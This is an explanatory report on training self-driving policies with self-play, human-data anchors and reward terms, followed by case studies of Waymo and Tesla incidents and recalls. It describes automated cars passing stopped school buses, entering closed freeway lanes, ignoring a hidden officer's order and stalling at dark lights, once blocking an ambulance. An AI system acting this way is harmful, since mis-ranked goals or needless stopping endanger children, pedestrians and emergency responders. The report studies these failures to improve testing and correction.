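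Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum had no further effect. A higher weight for caution doesn't always make driving safer. Distelzweig and colleagues set one network to three driving styles and found that the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can lead to unsafe encounters.

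Random weights also leave some conventions unchanged. In the van game, doubling the crash penalty makes drivers more careful, but both conventions remain stable. A population could include timid and bold drivers who all agree that the car in the blocked lane goes first. Training among them would prepare a policy for people with different priorities, but not for people who follow a different rule about who goes first.

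### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used human data to make self-play favour human habits. They first trained a network, called the anchor, to imitate 200 nine-second recordings of human driving, or 30 minutes in total. They then froze the anchor and trained a separate policy by self-play, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

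Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss smaller. The first term is the ordinary loss from proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it pushes the policy towards higher returns. The second is a penalty for departing from the anchor. In that term, $\tau$ gives the probability of each action under the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ gives it under the policy, and $o$ is what the car observes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

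$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the anchor waits behind the van 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time. If the policy waits 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04. If it goes 99% of the time, the divergence is about 3.8, and the weighted penalty is 0.29. When two conventions earn the same reward, a penalty of that size can make training favour the human one. The average covers the situations the policy meets in self-play, so the anchor influences the policy even in scenes that are missing from the recordings of human drivers.

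The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic, and also among copies of themselves:

| Training | At-fault collisions, replayed humans | Leaves the road, replayed humans | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes of human data | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
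| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions (those the scoring rule attributes to the tested car) by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. But the car also left the road more than twice as often, so the two failure rates combined fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

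The remaining collisions were milder. The share of them that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In videos, the anchored cars also kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions.

Some of this improvement may come from driving more slowly. The anchored cars took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, while cars trained by self-play alone took 3.8 seconds. The reward had no term for comfort or speed limits, and discounting encouraged the cars to arrive as soon as possible. A penalty for speeding might have produced part of the gain, but the study did not compare the anchor with a richer reward.

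On the 200 difficult scenes, the anchor helped less when the traffic could react. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, 30 minutes of data cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. With reactive cars controlled by a formula, it cut the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, and 3 hours of data cut it only to 3.6%. Formula-driven cars are also an imperfect stand-in for people, but the smaller gain is a reason to be careful about the main result.

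### A larger anchor, and separate pedestrians

*SPACeR* anchors the very small network that controls its simulated drivers to a much larger model of human traffic. During training, the larger model receives information about the whole scene, while each simulated driver receives information only about its own surroundings. The small network simulates about ten times as many scenes per second as a leading imitation model.

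The penalty also runs the other way, with the policy's probabilities first in the formula. Suppose there are two ways round an obstacle:

| Human drivers | Policy | Divergence, humans first | Divergence, policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half go each way | 99% go one way | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% go one way | Half go each way | 0.64 | 1.61 |

When a divergence penalty is used to keep the policy close to human driving, the order of the two distributions matters. Putting the policy first seems better suited to preventing strange conventions, because the larger penalty is then for choosing something that people rarely do, and the policy can still settle on one human habit. Putting humans first penalizes the policy more for abandoning an option that people use.

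The researchers measured realism with a Waymo test that compares simulated movements with recorded ones. Plain self-play scored 0.710, the anchored policy 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. Most of the gain came from the divergence penalty, and the separate reward for likely human actions did little by itself. Even a weak anchor, with a realism score of 0.64, produced a policy that scored 0.73.

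A high realism score doesn't always mean good driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the simulated one continued safely along the road, and so received a low score. The test can also reward a policy for repeating apparent collisions that were really sensor errors.

The team also trained pedestrians and cyclists as distinct agents. The network received a label for the type of road user it controlled and had separate outputs for each type. The realism score for pedestrians and cyclists rose from 0.648 with plain self-play to 0.729, or to 0.685 without the separate outputs. The measure comes from vehicle testing and does not cover whether people use crossings or stay on the pavement.

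Simulating pedestrians as distinct agents matters because a pedestrian on a fixed path can't wait, hurry or step back. The Tartu team used fixed paths, which may help explain why their cars so often drove round people instead of stopping. Cornelisse and colleagues let the policy control pedestrians and cyclists too, but their anchor learned only from recordings of cars, so it had no examples of how people walk or cycle.

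### What each remedy assumes

Developers can try to keep self-play close to human driving by adding reward terms, varying the weights or using a human anchor. Each remedy depends on a different assumption:

| Remedy | What has to be true | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More reward terms | Designers can name each convention and measure it in the simulator | Loopholes, and conventions nobody thought of |
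| Varied reward weights | Real drivers fall within the range of simulated ones | Everyone may share the same inhuman convention |
| Human anchor | The recorded drivers behave as people should and will where the car operates | Bad habits, or habits from somewhere else |

Reward terms suit rules that a simulator can check easily, such as stopping at a red light. They work less well for yielding. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way for a program to tell whether a car yielded at a stop line, and they propose learning such behaviour from human data. Researchers also disagree about how much work the terms involve. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and describe the approach as labour-intensive.

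*TerraZero* (2026), a paper on another self-play simulator, argues against anchors because they tie a policy to recorded behaviour and keep it from exploring freely. The results above suggest that this constraint can be loose. The policy trained with the anchor built from 30 minutes of data completed 97% of the replay tests without colliding or leaving the road, although the anchor itself completed only 37%.

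None of these studies compares all three remedies on the same scenes with the same amount of training. For now, the most sensible design combines them, with explicit terms for clear legal duties, an anchor for habits that are hard to define, and varied weights to represent unusually bold or timid drivers.

### Hostile training partners

Developers can also train the car against drivers who try to make it crash. This training affects all of the policy's later driving, whereas some planners compute a worst case before each move.

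Training against too many attackers can make the car useless in ordinary traffic. In the van game, going is worthwhile only if the other driver keeps coming less than 2.9% of the time. If 5% of training partners are attackers who always keep coming, and the car can't tell them from ordinary drivers, it will learn to wait for everyone. The car also learns nothing from some attacks, because no action could have prevented the crash.

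In 2024, Chris Zhang and colleagues addressed the second problem using asymmetric self-play. A teacher policy learns to create scenes that it can solve but a student policy cannot, and the student then learns to solve them. They reported fewer collisions in both ordinary and rare scenes. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulation, and it supports training on difficult but solvable scenes more than training on scenes designed only to make the student fail.

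Training against hostile drivers may also be the wrong preparation. The self-trained planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested scored 58.4 among aggressive simulated drivers but 44.3 among cautious ones. Cautious drivers often blocked the way, and a planner used to assertive traffic would have had little practice at getting past them. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training on recordings of hostile human driving and letting the anchor drive some of the other cars. The second idea would give the policy more practice with ordinary human behaviour.

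### Recorded people and local habits

Most of the evidence for human-compatible driving comes from tests that replay recordings of people, who never react to the policy being tested. Cornelisse and colleagues found that a policy trained against such recordings caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than any of their self-play versions. Its collision rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when it drove among copies of itself, which do react. A policy can therefore do well in replay tests by learning to avoid traffic that doesn't respond to it.

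An anchor can pass on human faults as well as human conventions. Self-play corrects the faults that the reward penalises, which is why the final policy drove much better than its anchor. But the reward in that study covered only arriving, colliding and leaving the road. If the recorded drivers sped or rolled through stop signs without crashing, the reward would have done little to remove those habits. The recordings came from expert drivers in Waymo's cars, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

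Nearly all these policies also receive lists of nearby objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends self-play to images with DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the action it should have taken. The learner would copy the expert's conventions along with its skill, so those conventions still need checking.

Conventions also vary by place. The Waymo recordings come from six American cities, where drivers at an all-way stop mostly go in order of arrival. On many small residential roads in Tartu, Estonia, drivers give way to traffic from the right. A system trained there with an anchor made from the American recordings could therefore learn the wrong order of priority. Since 30 minutes of data seems to be enough for an anchor, a developer could record a new one in each city, although none of these studies tested that.

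A local map supplies some of what the car needs, such as the direction of each lane. GIGAFLOW trained on mirrored maps and could then drive on either side of the road. But a map doesn't show who goes first when a van blocks one lane, or how drivers signal that they will wait. These simulators describe other vehicles by size, position, heading and speed but leave out their headlights, so a car trained this way can't learn that a flash from an oncoming driver means "go ahead" in some places and "stay where you are" in others.

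## Testing the goal and correcting it after release

A developer can make every choice described so far and still not know how the car will drive on a particular street. Testing the goal starts on paper, moves to simulated traffic, and continues for as long as the fleet is on the road.

### Comparing drives and changing the traffic

The cheapest check doesn't need a car. A reviewer writes down pairs of drives, decides which drive in each pair is better, and only then calculates how the specification ranks them. Knox and colleagues did this with crashes and parked cars, but it also works for conduct that injures nobody:

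| Drive A | Drive B | Better drive |
|---|---|---|
| Stays stopped for a school bus and holds up a second bus | Passes the school bus at 5 mph with nobody in sight | A |
| Slows down on a freeway for a line of cones | Drives between the cones at 60 mph to avoid a vehicle in its own lane | A |
| Waits behind the van | Pulls out and makes an oncoming driver brake at 3 m/s² | A |
| Stands for ten minutes at a dark traffic light, in the way of an ambulance | Treats the junction as an all-way stop and moves on | B |

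A specification that always favours stopping ranks the first three pairs correctly but not the last, so the list needs some pairs in which stopping is wrong. The reviewer should also lengthen each drive until the ranking changes. A weighted sum may rank the first pair correctly when the wait is short but favour passing the bus when it is long. The same can happen with the solid line and the van.

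In simulation, testers can run the same scenes with the other cars driven by recorded human behavior, reactive models or copies of the policy. The self-play studies found that a policy's collision rate can rise tenfold when the other cars are not driven by copies of it, so developers should report results for each kind of traffic separately. Some of the simulated drivers should also break the law, because a policy that has encountered only law-abiding drivers may treat a stream of cars passing a stopped school bus as a sign that the road is open.

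### Who caused the collision

Many tests count only at-fault collisions, so the score depends on how the testers assign fault. The GIGAFLOW policy collided in 0.42% of its Waymax scenes. The rate was 0.011%, about 37 times lower, when counting only the five collisions that its developers judged avoidable and the policy's fault. The developers may have judged every case correctly, but anyone who uses the lower figure relies on their definitions of fault and avoidability.

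In the earlier case, the car stops in the opposite lane and an inattentive driver hits it. The car is not at fault if fault lies with whoever hits a stationary vehicle, but it is if fault lies with whoever is on the wrong side of the road.

In 2023, Ashwin George and colleagues proposed a measure of causal responsibility called feasible action-space reduction. It counts how many safe options one road user takes away from another. In simplified form,

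$$F = \frac{N_{\text{expected}} - N_{\text{actual}}}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of safe actions the other driver would have had if the car had done what people expect of it, and $N_{\text{actual}}$ is the number left after what the car actually did.

Give the oncoming driver, at 30 mph, nine options: holding speed, or braking at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 m/s². If people expect the car to wait, and passing takes 6 seconds and 30 metres as before, the scores are:

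| Gap when the car pulls out | Braking needed | Safe options left | F, all nine options | F, only braking up to 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 metres | None | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 metres | 1.1 m/s² | 7 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 50 metres | 4.5 m/s² | 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

If a tester blames the car whenever $F$ exceeds 0.3, a collision after pulling out at 90 metres is the car's fault under the last column but not under the one before it. The choice of expected action matters even more, because $F$ is zero under both columns if local drivers usually pull out at 90 metres and the tester takes that as the expected action. Testers therefore have to set a standard of conduct before they calculate $F$, because they can't derive one from it.

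The measure has two advantages over a simple verdict. Testers can apply it to the driver as well as the car, since a driver who keeps approaching also limits the car's options. They can also calculate it for every pass, including those in which everyone braked in time.

A real collision raises the same problem. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

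That comparison begins when the child appears. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is also asking how the car should behave near schools at drop-off time. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one travelling at about 16 mph in the same distance, because $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$. The speeds are rounded, but a car going slightly slower might not have touched her. The car may therefore have reacted better than a person would and still approached too fast.

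### What crash statistics measure

Waymo said in late 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer. A year later, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), the company was claiming reductions of 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes with injuries. The insurance institute's figure cited earlier, 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, also shows a reduction and covers a wider range of crashes, including minor ones.

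Some of the crash figures used against Waymo are weak evidence. *California to Waymo* (2026), from the trucking news outlet Land Line, counts Waymo vehicles in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes (94%) reported in California by 19 November 2026. This share means little without the distance each company drove, and Waymo runs far more driverless cars than its rivals. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

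Deaths are harder to assess. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would average 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles, but would still have about a 9% chance of having none.

The larger difficulty is behavior that doesn't result in a crash. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo's software is meant to treat a dark light as an all-way stop, but many cars got stuck, and the remote staff who help stuck cars were overloaded. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, citing a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and crews had to move about 60 cars by hand.

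Measuring this kind of conduct requires counting opportunities to fail as well as failures. By late January 2026, bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had caught Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least two dozen times in about half a school year. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says the cars do better than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Two dozen violations in half a year is a rate of 48 a year, and at that rate the claim is true only if Waymo's cars made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

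### What kind of failure it was

To correct a fault, engineers need to know its cause. The specification may omit a goal or rank another goal above it. The software may have failed to detect something or encountered a situation that no rule covered.

An engineer with the car's log can test these explanations by manually correcting the recorded scene and rerunning the software on it. If the software then drives properly, perception was at fault. If it doesn't, the engineer can raise the neglected goal in the ranking and run the scene again. Outsiders have to rely mostly on regulators' summaries and manufacturers' recall reports.

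In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. This rules out a failure to detect the water, so the fault lay in how the cars responded. It is unclear whether the specification lacked a rule for deep water or gave that rule too low a priority.

### Stopped school buses

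The first school-bus investigation began in October 2025 with a video from Atlanta. A Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove round the front of it and down its left side. According to NHTSA, the car passed the extended stop arm and, on the other side of the bus, came near children who were getting off.

Waymo gave its explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars were designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car was stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on to clear the way. This is a clear example of a wrong priority, because the software put clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus.

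The priority had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A reviewer who had approved the priority before August would have had no reason to look at it again, because nobody had changed it.

Waymo installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November 2025 and linked 12 citations to the defect. But the defect may not explain all the incidents. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

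On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to Waymo's remote staff about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

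Here the software's classification was uncertain, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The design is also questionable, because one mistaken reply was enough to set the car moving. Engineers could have required a second opinion before a car passed anything that might be a school bus, though this would have made some waits longer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. These statements can both be true. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 21 in the next 30 school weeks, most came afterwards even though the weekly rate fell by 72%. Outsiders can't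 do this calculation with the real figures because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, NHTSA's document marks the totals as confidential.

### Freeway work zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall in June.

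NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a defect in 3,871 vehicles. Waymo says the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failed to recognise the work zone. According to the company, the Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closures. For the Bay Area cars, the "and/or" leaves open whether they missed the work zone or detected it and ranked something else above it. The remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, changing the priorities, and making cars slow down when they might be in a work zone.

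Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the return began in Phoenix in July, so the two accounts may refer to different stages.

The incidents resumed in the autumn, with eight involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, Waymo changed where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the 9 November incidents happened despite this change, and the company added further restrictions.

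### A traffic break and a hidden officer

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold everyone back while a crew clears the road ahead. The car briefly used the shoulder, and several officers had to block its path. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway.

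The designers seem not to have foreseen this situation, though they should have, because California drivers often meet traffic breaks. But the car may also have detected the police cars and, lacking a rule for them, treated them as slow traffic to overtake, or it may have misread their lights. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these happened.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into active work zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV thought the earlier corrections had failed. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but its cars still run on ordinary streets.

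On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns how the vehicles respond to closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The other concerns how they respond to officers' hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the update for the hand-signal recall on 6 November.

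The second recall follows a collision on 8 May. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software didn't reliably retain an officer's order while the officer was out of sight.

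The car had recognised the signal correctly, so the fault lay more in its memory than in its vision. Its belief about the world, in the sense used at the start, should have included an order that stays in force until someone lifts it.

### Assertive driving and Tesla

Some journalists link Waymo's incidents to a change in driving style. In December 2025, Wilkins wrote in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the company had begun reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* suggests that the change may have made the cars behave more rashly.

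The timing fits, but the recall reports give other causes for the school-bus and work-zone incidents. Neither article includes measurements that would test the idea, such as the gaps the cars accepted before and after the update. Those measurements are worth requesting because, if Waymo did raise the reward for progress, the change would have made several unrelated rules easier to outweigh at once.

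Tesla's case is harder to diagnose. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software, including running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. The inquiry was based on 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A report that a car ran a red light doesn't show whether the software missed the light, applied the wrong lane's signal or had learned that people sometimes go through. The software also requires human supervision, so every violation involves a driver who didn't intervene in time. NHTSA has since opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

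### Ways to correct a fleet

Waymo owns every affected vehicle and can update them all remotely, so a software recall doesn't bring the cars back to a garage. It had finished the school-bus and hand-signal updates before it filed those recalls. In such cases the filing is mainly a way to inform the public and the regulator of what went wrong. It also gives NHTSA something to check later, as the recall query shows. The weakness is that the manufacturer describes its own defect. The safety researcher Philip Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall failed to address the problem fully.

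Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to the manufacturers of driverless cars. Before then, an officer who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket. Each notice creates a dated record of bad driving, even when there is no collision. That record matters more than any fine would. Austin's school district issued $300 tickets, so 19 violations would have cost Waymo $5,700, while the company's annual revenue is above $350 million, according to GSMinfo.

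An operating restriction is quicker, because a regulator can impose one without knowing the cause. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the California DMV can restrict just part of a company's operations, such as freeway driving. Elsewhere, the company may make that decision. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it would. The district said Waymo refused.

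Restrictions also have drawbacks, since cars that can't use freeways take longer routes on streets with more pedestrians and cyclists. The regulator has to decide when to lift the restriction, and the DMV wants evidence that the cars can respond properly to work zones and emergency vehicles.

Collecting that evidence from road driving alone would take a long time. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. If they returned to the same amount of freeway driving, about 11 days without an incident would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, but showing that it had fallen tenfold would take about 109 days without one. With a tenth of the driving, it would take three years. The true periods are probably longer, because these estimates treat the incidents as independent, and three cars entered one closure together. Staged closures on a test track and varied simulations can provide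 more encounters in less time.

No federal standard yet defines how an automated car should drive. NHTSA doesn't approve systems before release, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards, which mostly concern equipment. In both the school-bus and the June work-zone recall reports, the space for naming a violated federal standard is blank. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt some equipment rules, such as those on wipers and gear selectors, to vehicles without manual controls. Performance standards for driving itself are still in preparation. They could require every company to pass the same work-zone and school-bus tests, ideally with some versions kept private so that no company could train its cars on them.

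### Why a fix may not carry over

One kind of behaviour can have several causes. Waymo's November 2025 update stopped the software from putting a priority vehicle's progress ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Two months later, another car passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer, which the update couldn't prevent. Anyone who judged the update only by whether it removed the original defect would call it a success, even though the behaviour had happened again.

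A fix can also be too narrow. The June work-zone update improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but the traffic break on Interstate 280 was for clearing debris. If the improvement depended on detecting a work zone, it may not have applied there. This inference rests on one sentence in a recall report, though engineers could easily check it by running the scene with and without cones.

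Correcting priorities one pair at a time is slow. The 19 rules that Chang and colleagues tested form 171 pairs, and a rulebook with 200 rules has 19,900. Each correction can also cause the opposite mistake. A car that slows down whenever it might be in a work zone will sometimes brake in fast traffic for a single stray cone. If real closures and false alarms each occurred once every 1,000 miles, half of these slowdowns would be unnecessary, and each would put following drivers at some risk.

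Besides patching the publicized case, developers can keep every past incident as a permanent test and run it on each new release. This might have caught the August 2025 change in prediction. They can also test the fix on variations that the engineers did not see while writing it. For the school bus, these could include a bus facing the other way, a broken light, a steady flow of human drivers passing the bus, and a remote agent who gives a wrong answer.

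They can also look for a more general rule. A bus's stop arm, an officer's raised hand and a row of police cars across a freeway all mean that drivers must wait until someone lifts the order. A rule to wait until then would cover all three, even when a lorry briefly hides the officer. The rule would also need to specify when the order ends, because an officer may walk away without waving the car on, and a car that kept waiting would block the junction, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout.
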